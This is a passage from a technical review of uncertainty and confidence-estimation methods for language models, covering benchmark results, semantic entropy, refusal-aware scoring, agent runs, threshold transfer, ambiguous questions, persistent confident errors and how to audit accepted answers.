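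The table excludes the eccentricity method because its results look like a sign error. Its AUROC was about 0.26 on TriviaQA with both Llama models, while closely related methods scored between 0.81 and 0.84. Swapping high and low scores would turn 0.26 into 0.74. With several models and tasks, eccentricity scored above 0.5 just where the related methods scored below it, which also fits a swap. Vashurin and colleagues found it among the three best methods for models that reveal only their text. An error of this kind changes a method's score by more than most of the real differences between methods.

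The methods also can't all have scored the same answers. Most of the GSM8K results for Qwen3-4B imply that about 4% of its answers were right. If so, even a perfect ranking would give an accuracy of about 17%, averaged over all possible shares of questions answered, but the published figure for reported confidence is 31%. Perhaps asking the model for a confidence score changed its answers. Whatever the cause, those GSM8K results partly reflect differences between prompts.

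Ou and colleagues conclude that two methods, Deg and EigV, are the best overall. Both measure how similar the sampled answers are in meaning, and Deg is the similarity method in the LM-Polygraph table. The probability of the whole answer comes next in the ranking, which averages seven measures over the four small models. The two comparisons therefore agree fairly well about which methods are good on average, but they are much less informative about a particular combination of model and task. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B, the probability of the whole answer scored 0.85 and Deg scored 0.76. With DeepSeek-V3 on HumanEval, Deg scored 0.41.

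### Semantic entropy

Several of the leading methods build on semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues took up again in 2024. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of possibilities. Earlier methods measured it over the exact text of the answers, so they treated two wordings of the same answer as a sign of uncertainty. Semantic entropy measures it over meanings:

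1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Compare the answers in pairs, using a second model that judges whether one statement follows from another. If each answer follows from the other, put them in the same group.
3. Work out each group's share of the total, either from the token probabilities or by counting answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares $q_m$:

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_m q_m \ln q_m$$

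Suppose a model is asked ten times who directed *Fight Club*. Eight answers name Fincher, in four different wordings that each occur twice, and two name Coppola in identical words. If we count each wording separately, there are five possibilities with a share of 0.2 each, and the entropy is 1.61. The entropy would be the same if the model had named five different directors twice each, although that would suggest that its answers are much less reliable. If we group the answers by meaning, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy falls to 0.50, while five different directors would still give 1.61.

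In recent comparisons, semantic entropy does fairly well but is not the best method. Vashurin and colleagues found it among the best for summaries and translations, but on question answering its average ratio was 0.43 with Mistral and 0.35 with Stable LM 2, compared with 0.48 and 0.43 for the probability of the whole answer. Ou and colleagues report that on TriviaQA, counting the groups did at least as well as semantic entropy with all four small models. With Llama-3.2-1B, the count had an AUROC of 0.81 and semantic entropy had 0.77.

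### When the model reasons first

Many people now use models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When Ou and colleagues repeated their tests with a prompt that asks for reasoning, many of the results changed completely. The AUROC figures for Qwen3-1.7B show this change. Each cell gives the result when the model answers immediately, followed by the result when it reasons first.

| Method | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
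|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | 0.70 → 0.84 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.60 |
| BSDetector | 0.72 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 → 0.81 | 0.46 → 0.74 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.47 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.57 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.37 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.59 |
| Reported confidence | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.66 → 0.50 |

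On GSM8K, BSDetector ranked last of the six methods when the model answered immediately and first when it reasoned before answering. Reported confidence fell from first to last, although its score hardly changed.

This is probably because reasoning changed which answers were right. Without it, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 2% or 3% of the maths problems and often repeated the same wrong number. EigV had a calibration error of 0.83 because its scores were high and nearly all the answers were wrong. With reasoning, about 70% of the answers were right, the wrong ones varied more, and the calibration error fell to 0.04. Agreement between sampled answers works when right answers recur and wrong ones vary, which depends on the model and the task as much as on the method.

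Reasoning improved the ranking measures by 33% on GSM8K and 4.5% on TriviaQA, and worsened them by 2% on HumanEval, averaged over the small models and the methods. The 33% overstates the gain in discrimination, because two of the three ranking measures also rise when a model gets more answers right. The HumanEval change is too small to mean much, because with only 164 problems, each AUROC there is uncertain by four or five percentage points.

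### What an AUROC means in errors

An AUROC doesn't directly measure how many mistakes will go undetected. For example, the best result for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA was an AUROC of 0.836, for EigV. The model got about half of the questions right, so we can assume that 500 of 1,000 answers are right. To convert the AUROC into numbers of errors, we also have to assume how the scores are distributed. The usual choice is two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones.

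If the system then gives only the 500 answers with the highest scores, 378 are right and 122 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 50% to 24%. The system also withholds 122 right answers. A user who needs 90% of the answers to be right can get only about 196 of the 1,000, and the system then withholds 324 right answers.

| AUROC | Wrong answers among the top 500 | Answers given if 90% must be right | Right answers withheld at that level |
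|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 178 | 6 | 494 |
| 0.836 | 122 | 196 | 324 |
| 0.93 | 74 | 424 | 119 |

An AUROC of 0.70, which is common in these comparisons, is therefore almost useless to someone who needs 90% accuracy from this model. It could still help an editor decide which answers to check first. The figures for 90% accuracy depend heavily on the tails of the bell curves, so real systems could do better or worse. They do much worse if some wrong answers have the highest scores, as in the earlier selection example.

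### Questions that a model should not answer

The five benchmarks above assume that every question has an answer and that every mistake is equally bad. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Half of its 15,000 questions are answerable, and the other half have a false premise or too little information, so the model should refuse or ask for clarification. Each question also has its own penalty for a wrong answer. The researchers set these penalties by having language models select, from four questions at a time, the ones where a mistake would do the most and the least harm. They then combined these choices into a single scale and compared some of the results with human judgments.

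A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses the question's cost $L$, and refusing an answerable question loses 2 points. For an answerable question, a model with probability $p$ of being right should therefore answer when

$$p - (1-p)L \ge -2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge \frac{L-2}{L+1}$$

If $L$ is 10, the threshold is 0.73. It would be 0.91 if refusals cost nothing.

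Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with extended reasoning switched off. In their main comparison, they recorded only whether a model answered or refused, which amounts to a confidence score of 1 or 0. Their percentages for two of the models convert to roughly the following counts per 1,000 questions.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 674 | 427 |
| Right answers | 375 | 309 |
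| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 112 | 78 |
| Answers to unanswerable questions | 188 | 41 |
| Answerable questions refused | 13 | 113 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy of all 20 models on answerable questions, but it scored 0.73 on the benchmark's overall measure, which runs from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest overall score, 0.82. It gave 66 fewer right answers per 1,000 questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 180 fewer wrong ones.

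But the comparison depends heavily on how many questions are unanswerable. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and half of the questions are unanswerable, Gemini averages 0.19 points per question and GPT-5.6 Sol averages −0.24. If only one question in ten is unanswerable and each model behaves as before, Gemini falls to −0.21 and GPT-5.6 Sol rises to −0.03, so GPT-5.6 Sol becomes the better choice. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, Gemini stays ahead in both cases. A benchmark in which half the questions are unanswerable is a good test of whether models can refuse, but a company would need to know what share of its own questions are unanswerable before using the ranking to choose a model.

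Reasoning doesn't reliably help here. Switching it on for the model MiMo V2.5 produced about 66 more right answers per 1,000 questions but also 122 more answers to unanswerable ones, and the overall score fell from 0.75 to 0.69. Lei and colleagues tested three other models this way. Two barely changed overall, and the third gained 0.03. All four became more likely to answer unanswerable questions. This effect can't be seen on GSM8K, where grading only checks for the right number and so never gives credit for a refusal.

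### Scoring a whole sequence of actions

Agents are systems in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, such as searching, running code and editing files. A user cares whether the whole task succeeds, and good confidence scores for the steps aren't enough to determine how likely that is. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, has 0.95 confidence in each, and is right in exactly 95% of steps, so its step scores are perfectly calibrated. If its errors are independent, about 60% of runs contain no error. If all the errors fall in the same few runs, 95% of runs contain no error. If no run has more than one error, only 50% do.

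In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a counterexample, then test real agents using four models and up to 50 steps. They found that errors within a run are related, so multiplying the step scores gives the wrong probability for the run. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

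They measured calibration error at several checkpoints during a run, because a warning after the last step comes too late to prevent anything. Combining the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, much as the overall average hid the errors on obscure films in the earlier example. Mistakes may also be hardest to undo at late checkpoints.

Lin and colleagues add that some of an agent's uncertainty comes from unreliable tools and changing surroundings. No method that examines only the model can measure that part.

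### Calibration of the newest models

Recent studies of the most capable models give little information about calibration. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model predicted a chemical property of 150 molecules per dataset and stated a standard deviation for its error. The study assessed only whether larger stated uncertainties went with larger errors, which doesn't measure calibration. UtilityBench's main comparison doesn't measure it either, because it reduces confidence to answering or refusing.

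In these comparisons, the most recent calibration errors for single answers, rather than agents' runs, are those Ou and colleagues published in June 2026 for DeepSeek-V3, by then an older model. When the model answered immediately, the errors of the seven methods ranged from 0.03 to 0.22 on TriviaQA, from 0.15 to 0.58 on GSM8K and from 0.30 to 0.56 on HumanEval. None of these figures is for reported confidence. Several of the methods also don't produce probabilities directly, so their calibration error depends partly on how researchers convert their output to a scale from 0 to 1.

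Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination. Vashurin and colleagues recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which brought almost every method's scores closer to the actual quality of the responses without noticeably worsening how they ranked the responses. But they fitted the correction to questions from the same datasets as the test questions, and a correction or threshold fitted to one set of questions can fail on another.

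The newest models did about as well at discrimination as conventional statistical methods trained on the same molecules. Busch and colleagues measured the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they put the molecules in the same order. Most results were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the highest on data the models had not memorised was 0.46. Even ideal uncertainties would score below 1, because a very uncertain prediction is sometimes right by luck. But at the correlations found, a chemist who measured only the molecules with the largest stated uncertainties would miss many of the worst errors.

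### How benchmark questions differ from real ones

Models may have seen a benchmark's answers during training. Busch and colleagues included one dataset, on how well substances dissolve in water, that six of their seven models had partly memorised. The rank correlation there was higher, at about 0.4 to 0.6, and the models stated smaller uncertainties for molecules whose values they could recall. This is reasonable, but it makes the method look better than it would on new molecules. TriviaQA and GSM8K have been public for years, so newer models' results on them may be inflated in the same way.

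Benchmark questions also tend to concern well-known things. Vashurin and colleagues tested whether uncertainty methods can find false claims inside longer texts, which is closer to how people use chatbots. They had models write biographies of 100 people, then used GPT-4 to split the texts into claims and check each one. Claim-conditioned probability was the best method for English, with an AUROC of 0.74 for biographies written by Mistral. For Chinese biographies written by a different model, it scored 0.61, and the plain probability of the claim scored 0.51. The 100 people came from GPT-4's list of the most famous people since 1900. The test therefore left out people such as local politicians, and a model is more likely to invent facts about someone who rarely appears in its training data.

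For short factual questions, a good method will probably rank a right answer above a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time, and the probability the model assigns to the whole answer is a sensible first choice when it is available. For longer answers, comparing several samples is usually better. For code, benchmark results are too close to chance to recommend any method without testing it on the intended model. Developers still have to measure calibration on their own questions, because the published figures vary too much between tasks.

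Even on the benchmark's own questions, an average can't show how a method fails. Suppose a method has an AUROC of 0.85 on 1,000 answers, 250 of them wrong. If 20 of the wrong answers had the highest confidence scores, the AUROC would fall only to about 0.78. A slightly weaker method with no such failures could also have an AUROC of 0.78, but it would be far safer for a user who accepts only the most confident answers.

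## Tests designed to make the methods fail

Because benchmark averages can hide serious failures, researchers also evaluate a score under conditions where they expect it to fail, such as misleading instructions or questions with several right answers. Such a test can show that a failure exists and how severe it is, but not how often it occurs in practice, because the researchers chose how many difficult cases to include. In the earlier break-even calculation, the test helps estimate the loss per unusual case but not the share of unusual cases.

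Suppose a researcher writes 200 trick questions, and a model gives confident wrong answers to 120 of them. This 60% failure rate applies only to trick questions. Someone who asks the model such questions every day has reason to worry, but if only one in 10,000 of their questions is a trick question, they have little reason to worry unless the stakes are very high.

### Moving a threshold to new questions

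A user who wants to accept some answers and check others needs a threshold, and usually sets it with labelled cases. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a threshold set on one dataset still works on another. They compared 19 methods on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. For each method, they used 500 labelled answers to find the threshold that would catch a target share of wrong answers. They then applied that threshold to 1,000 other answers and measured how far the share of wrong answers it caught was from the target. They repeated this for targets from 0 to 100% and averaged the differences.

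An average of 0.05 means that the share of errors caught differed from the target by 5 percentage points on average. Flagging every answer regardless of the target would give 0.5. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B on questions from TriviaQA. Natural Questions is a set of real search queries.

| Method | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on Natural Questions | Set on GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
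| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Deg (similarity of sampled answers) | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| SAPLMA (trained error detector) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Reported confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Most of the differences in the first column are probably due to chance. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, 500 labelled cases contain only about 125 errors, and sampling alone would produce an average difference of about 0.03. The differences in the last column are much too large to be due to chance, except perhaps the one for semantic entropy.

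A threshold set on one dataset can fail on another even when the method ranks answers equally well on both. Suppose a model's scores are 0.2 lower on maths than on trivia, for right and wrong answers alike. The AUROC is the same on both, but a threshold set on maths is 0.2 too low for trivia and lets many wrong answers through.

The pattern was less regular with GPT-4o-mini. Semantic entropy did slightly better with the maths threshold (0.045) than with the trivia threshold (0.060). LARS, a small model trained on labelled answers to predict errors from token probabilities, did much worse with the maths threshold (0.289) than with the trivia threshold (0.048). In the TriviaQA test, only four of the 19 methods stayed below 0.10 for every combination of model and threshold.

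The measure doesn't show whether a threshold caught too few errors or too many, and only catching too few is dangerous. It also doesn't give the error rate among accepted answers, which can change even if the threshold transfers perfectly. Suppose a threshold always catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones. If a quarter of all answers are wrong, 7.7% of the accepted ones are wrong. If half of all answers are wrong, 20% of the accepted ones are. A user who moves to harder questions therefore needs new labelled cases, whichever method they use.

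### Altered prompts and long answers

Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompts. Putting three earlier questions and answers before the actual question, as in a continuing chat, made little difference to nearly all the methods. Typing errors in one or two characters didn't matter much either. But these tests measured only how well the scores ranked answers. A change that raised every score by the same amount would not have shown up, although it would make an existing threshold too lenient.

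A third change, to the prompt, did reduce performance. Bakman and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to "Be confident in your responses" and to avoid hesitation, and used an automated search to find a similar prompt for GPT-4o-mini. Performance dropped most for the methods based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, and less for those that compare sampled answers. They call these prompts adversarial, but a company could easily add such an instruction to make its chatbot sound more professional, without realising that it affects the scores.

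Long answers are also difficult because they can mix true and false claims. A biography may contain thirty claims, so one score for the whole text is of little use. Bakman and colleagues had a model split long answers into claims, then tried three ways of scoring each claim. Scoring the claim as an answer to the original question worked worst. Scoring it as an answer to a narrower question, generated to fit the claim, worked better. Having the model answer that narrower question afresh generally worked best. If the new answer matched the claim, the claim got the new answer's score. Otherwise, it got the highest possible uncertainty. Averaging over five such questions usually improved the results further. Even so, the methods ranked claims less well than they ranked short answers.

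### Questions with several right answers

Sampled agreement is based on the idea that a model that can answer a question correctly will give the same answer each time. This works for "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", where the only right answer is insulin. It works less well for "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", where an accurate model might name a different suitable drug each time. Both examples come from *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025), which explains mathematically why many methods succeed on the first kind of question and fail on the second.

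They assume that each possible answer *a* has a true share $p^*(a)$, and compare this with the share $p(a)$ of the model's answers that give it. The model's error is

$$\text{error} = \sum_a p^*(a)\,\ln\frac{p^*(a)}{p(a)}$$

This is zero if the model's shares match the true ones. If only one answer is right, the error is simply −ln *p*(right answer).

Suppose a question has one right answer, and a model answers Fincher 40% of the time, Coppola 35% and Tarantino 25%. Whichever name is right, its share is at most 0.40, so the error is at least −ln 0.40, or 0.92. The error is therefore always large when the answers are widely spread.

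Agreement doesn't guarantee a small error, because the model may be confidently wrong. But a model with a small average error can't be confidently wrong very often. If a wrong answer has a share of 0.99, the right one has at most 0.01, and the error is at least 4.6. If the average error is 0.23, at most 5% of questions can have an error that large. So if the model gives one answer at least 99% of the time on half of all questions, it is wrong on at most 10% of those. That limit is far too loose for a user who can tolerate only 1%.

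Neither result holds when several answers are right. If the question is to name one part of the fire triangle, a model that gives heat, fuel and oxygen a third of the time each is close to perfect. The same split would be a sign of ignorance if only one answer were right. The true probabilities could match the model's exactly, making the error zero, or the answer the model gives least often could have a true probability of 1, making the error at least ln *K* for *K* possible answers. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish them.

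Tomov and colleagues tested this on two sets of ambiguous questions, MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions). To estimate the true shares, they counted how often Wikipedia links each answer to the subject of the question. Each figure below is the chance that a method assigns more uncertainty to whichever of two questions has the larger error, so guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover six models for every method except the disagreement method.

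| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the methods did worse than guessing.

These results don't show that the methods fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. One question asks for a princess in *Frozen*, and the Wikipedia counts give Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. A model that answers Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% is always right, yet its error is 0.89. A model that gives the only right answer to an unambiguous question 41% of the time has the same error. Someone who just wants a correct answer has no reason to care how often the model answers Anna rather than Elsa.

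### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

In the later paper *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) judged answers by whether they were acceptable. They wrote three versions of each of 539 questions. The first has a single right answer. The second asks for any one of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out something essential, so only a request for clarification counts as correct. They tested 16 methods on five models and scored them with a version of the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

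| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Mix of clear and unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Reported confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Semantic density combines token probabilities with similarity in meaning. All 16 methods did worse on both harder tests, but most kept well over half of their advantage over guessing. For a user who cares only about correctness, ambiguity therefore seems to seriously weaken these methods without making them useless.

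If a question has five equally good answers, each gets a probability of about 0.2, so a right answer scores as low as a guess. If a question is unclear, the score is too high because the models almost always answer one interpretation confidently instead of asking for clarification. Lowering the threshold to accept more of the varied right answers would therefore also let through more answers to unclear questions. Goloburda and colleagues found no method that handled both problems well.

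How well reported confidence worked depended heavily on the model. On questions with one right answer, it scored 0.86 with GPT-4.1 but only 0.43 with Llama-3.1-8B. On questions with several right answers, it remained competitive with other methods when used with GPT-4.1, but its performance fell sharply with Llama-3.3-70B. A newer model might well do better on all of these tests, but we can't determine that from the averages.

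### Mistakes that a model always makes

Repeated sampling can reveal that a model is unsure, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Suppose a model gives the same right answer every time to 80% of questions and the same wrong answer every time to 5%. Its answers to the other 15% vary. Half of its first answers to these are wrong, and each further sample has a 60% chance of repeating the first answer. A user accepts the first answer only if all the further samples agree with it.

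| Further samples | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 8.5% |
| 9 | 6.0% |
| 99 | 5.9% |

Sampling soon removes nearly all the unstable answers, but the error rate can't fall below 5/85, or 5.9%. A fixed mistake and a fixed right answer both produce perfect agreement, so more samples can't separate them.

Such mistakes seem to be common. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts a wrong answer as a delusion if it scores higher than the average for the model's right answers. The figures below are for sampled agreement on TriviaQA.

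| Model | Wrong answers | Delusions, as a share of all answers | Delusions, as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8% | 5.8% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4% | 9.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 12.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7% | 10.4% | 41.9% |

The larger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes were confident. Llama-3.3-70B answered 82.3% of questions correctly. Even if all of those correct answers had scored above the cut-off, 10% of the answers above it would be wrong. The true figure must be higher, because the cut-off is the average score of the correct answers and some of them fall below it.

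*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) also reports that as models grow, errors that recur in every sample stay as frequent or become more frequent, while other errors become much rarer. Xu and colleagues' results are more mixed. On Natural Questions, delusions rose from 24.5% to 56.2% of wrong answers between the two Llama models, but fell from 31.5% to 21.7% between the two Qwen models.

The definition also makes delusion rates hard to compare across methods. When confidence was measured by what the model reported, about 77% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers on TriviaQA counted as delusions. If a model reports nearly the same high confidence for everything, its confidence in most wrong answers will exceed almost any average, so this rate may reflect the confidence score more than the mistakes.

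Asking the model to check itself isn't a reliable remedy. When Xu and colleagues asked models to reconsider their answers, they kept delusions more often than other wrong answers. Fine-tuning models to answer "I don't know" also worked less well on delusions.

Repetition in the training data seems to be part of the cause. Xu and colleagues trained models on facts about fictional things, including false versions of some facts. Delusions increased fastest when the false versions agreed with one another. When the false versions varied, the models became less accurate, but delusions didn't rise in the same way. This supports the assumption in the earlier selection example that confident errors come from mistakes repeated in the training text.

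*Position* describes most current methods as clustering algorithms and calls them "fundamentally blind to factual reality". That overstates how badly they perform, since semantic entropy often separates right from wrong answers quite well, but it is a fair description of sampling when a model repeats the same mistake in every sample.

### When very few errors are allowed

A user who needs a low error rate depends on the most confident answers, where fixed mistakes do the most harm. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) examined this with four small models on one trivia benchmark and two medical ones. They used labelled cases to set each threshold for a target error rate between 5% and 30%, then measured the actual rate on new questions.

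With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84, but a large group of answers, including many wrong ones, tied at or near zero entropy. A threshold can't separate tied answers. If 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those are wrong, the user must accept all 400 or none, so the lowest possible error rate is 15% and a user with a 5% target can't use the score.

Phillips and colleagues tested Ministral-8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Using semantic entropy or either of two related scores, they couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly every answer. They call this limit a risk floor. When they set a threshold for a stricter target, the actual error rate stayed well above the target.

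### Combined scores and trained detectors

Phillips and colleagues address this problem by adding a detector trained on past mistakes. As a model processes a question, it produces internal activations, which are long lists of numbers. The detector is a logistic regression that uses these numbers to predict whether the answer will be right. A second regression then combines this prediction with the entropy score. Because the detector learns from labelled answers, it can give different scores to two answers that the model repeats equally consistently.

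The detector was better than semantic entropy for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.89 against 0.84) and worse for Llama-3.2-3B (0.81 against 0.88). The two scores were only moderately correlated, so combining them can help. Averaged over the four models, the combination improved most measures on all three benchmarks and lowered the risk floor on BioASQ. But on the hardest benchmark, adding the detector to semantic entropy did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets.

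How well a trained detector works may also depend on the questions it was trained on. SAPLMA and LARS, the two trained methods in Bakman and colleagues' comparison, both did badly with at least one threshold taken from another dataset. Someone who trains a detector on trivia to fix one hidden failure may introduce another by using it on contracts.

Combining many scores gives smaller gains. Bakman and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to put the scores from all 19 methods on a common scale, then tried several ways of combining them. The figures are prediction rejection ratios.

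| | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Simple average of rescaled scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model of recalibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

A simple average gained 0.06 in one case and lost 0.10 in another. The linear model never did worse than the best single method, which is useful because a developer wouldn't know in advance which method was best. But running 19 methods on every answer takes a lot of computation.

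Combining scores helps least when they all come from the same model, because a mistake the model makes consistently can raise all of them. On TriviaQA, combining output probability, sampled agreement and the probability of "True" reduced Llama-3.3-70B's delusions only from 9.2% of all answers with sampled agreement alone to 7.7%, still above the 5.6% with output probability alone.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) trains a classifier to estimate whether a question is ambiguous, then uses that estimate to adjust the predicted chance of an error. With Qwen3-14B, the adjustment raised semantic entropy's prediction rejection ratio from 0.42 to 0.51 on ambiguous questions and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. With the paper's six uncertainty scores combined, the gains were only about 0.02 and 0.03.

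The improvement may not come from recognising ambiguity. The classifier did that poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.62 on TriviaQA, and using the actual ambiguity labels raised semantic entropy's ratio on that dataset only to 0.67. For another score, the classifier's estimates raised the ratio from 0.20 to 0.57, while the actual labels didn't help at all. The classifier's output probably carries other information about errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose their settings using the same data on which they report results, and they acknowledge that this may make the results too optimistic.

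Evidence from outside the model addresses fixed mistakes more directly. Xu and colleagues had three other models vote on each answer and accepted it only if enough agreed. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, their results convert to the following counts per 1,000 questions.

| Votes required | Right answers accepted | Delusions accepted | Other wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted answers |
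|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 693 | 73 | 215 | 29% |
| 1 of 3 | 588 | 43 | 76 | 17% |
| 2 of 3 | 472 | 28 | 35 | 12% |
| 3 of 3 | 311 | 12 | 15 | 8% |

Requiring all three votes removed most delusions, but also more than half of the right answers. The share of delusions among accepted errors rose from a quarter to nearly half, probably because the models make some of the same mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* also uses a second model, but feeds its internal activations to a detector instead of using its vote. The paper reports a significant improvement in detecting consistent errors in three model families.

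Giving the model relevant documents resulted in fewer lost answers. With 20 retrieved passages per question, Llama-3.1-8B's right answers rose from 69.3% to 88.2%, and delusions (confident errors) fell from 7.3% to 2.6% of answers. This requires documents that cover the questions, and the remaining delusion rate is still too high for some uses.

### From a found failure to its frequency

None of these tests can establish that a method isn't useful unless someone also estimates how common the difficult conditions are. Suppose that among answers a user would accept, 3% are wrong when the question is clear and 30% when it is ambiguous. If a check costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 10, the user can tolerate an error rate of 10%. The method is therefore worth using if the share of ambiguous questions among accepted answers is below

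$$\frac{0.10-0.03}{0.30-0.03} \approx 0.26$$

The available estimates of ambiguity fall on both sides of 26%. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite figures of over 50% for natural queries and about 16% for TriviaQA. They also used a language model to label TriviaQA questions as clear or underspecified. About 48% must have been labelled underspecified, since Qwen3-14B was right on 75.9% of the clear questions, 67.5% of the underspecified ones and 71.9% overall. So estimates for a single dataset can differ by a factor of three, depending on what counts as ambiguous. These estimates are also shares of all questions, while the user needs the share among accepted answers.

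Logs of real questions can supply better estimates for conditions that software can recognise. A company can easily count long answers, questions in Finnish or prompts that tell the model to sound confident. Ambiguity is harder because the classifiers make so many mistakes. Suppose one flags 60% of ambiguous questions and 30% of clear ones. If 20% of questions are ambiguous, it flags 36% of them. A small labelled sample can correct this:

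$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.36-0.30}{0.60-0.30} = 0.20$$

But if the false alarm rate is 33%, the true share is only 11%, so the labelled sample has to be large enough to estimate that rate precisely.

Logs alone can't show how common persistent mistakes are, because confident wrong answers look the same in them as confident right ones. Finding these mistakes requires an audit, in which someone checks a random sample of accepted answers against an independent source. User complaints can't replace the audit, because people rarely report errors they don't notice. A grader that learned the same mistakes can't replace it either, because it is likely to mark them correct.

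The stress tests can still make an audit more informative by suggesting where to look. Suppose a company has 10,000 accepted answers and a second model disagrees with 1,000 of them. The auditor checks 200 answers from each group and finds 30 errors among the disagreements and 2 among the rest. The overall error rate is not 32 out of 400, or 8%, because the audit deliberately included too many disagreements. Weighting each group by its real size gives

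$$0.1 \times 15\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 2.4\%$$

A user who can tolerate a 10% error rate could accept all of these answers, although checking the disagreements would save money. A user who can tolerate only 1% should check the disagreements. The audit doesn't yet justify accepting the rest at that tolerance, because 2 errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate of about 3%.

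## Whether the scores measure the model's own confidence

The tests described so far compare a score with whether the answer is right. They don't show whether the score also measures the model's credence, meaning its own degree of confidence. Keeling and Street argue that even if language models have credences, the usual methods may not track them at all.

Keeling and Street understand credences as mental states that, together with what an agent wants, explain what it does. Some evidence that models have such states comes from probes, small networks that read a model's internal activations and can predict better than chance whether a statement is true. But a probe could also succeed by detecting the model's desires, if those happened to correlate with the truth. Even a real belief might be all-or-nothing rather than held with some degree of confidence. Keeling and Street therefore leave open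 whether models have credences and ask whether the scores would reveal credences if models did have them.

### Chance and settings

A model that reports its confidence as 95% might, by chance, have written 90% or 99% instead, so Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly indicate a credence. But they think it plausible to infer a credence of about 95% if nearly all of 100 repeated reports lie between 93% and 97%. People's reports vary in much the same way. Their argument therefore shows that a single report is a noisy measurement, and the noise may be small.

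Sampled agreement has a more serious problem, its dependence on the temperature and top-p settings described earlier. If the model's raw score for token $k$ is $x_k$, the probability of that token at temperature $T$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers, Fincher and Coppola, and gives Fincher a probability of 0.8 at a temperature of 1. At other temperatures, it gives Fincher the following probabilities.

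| Temperature | Share of answers that name Fincher |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 |

The model's weights are the same in every row, so its credence presumably is too. At most one row can show it.

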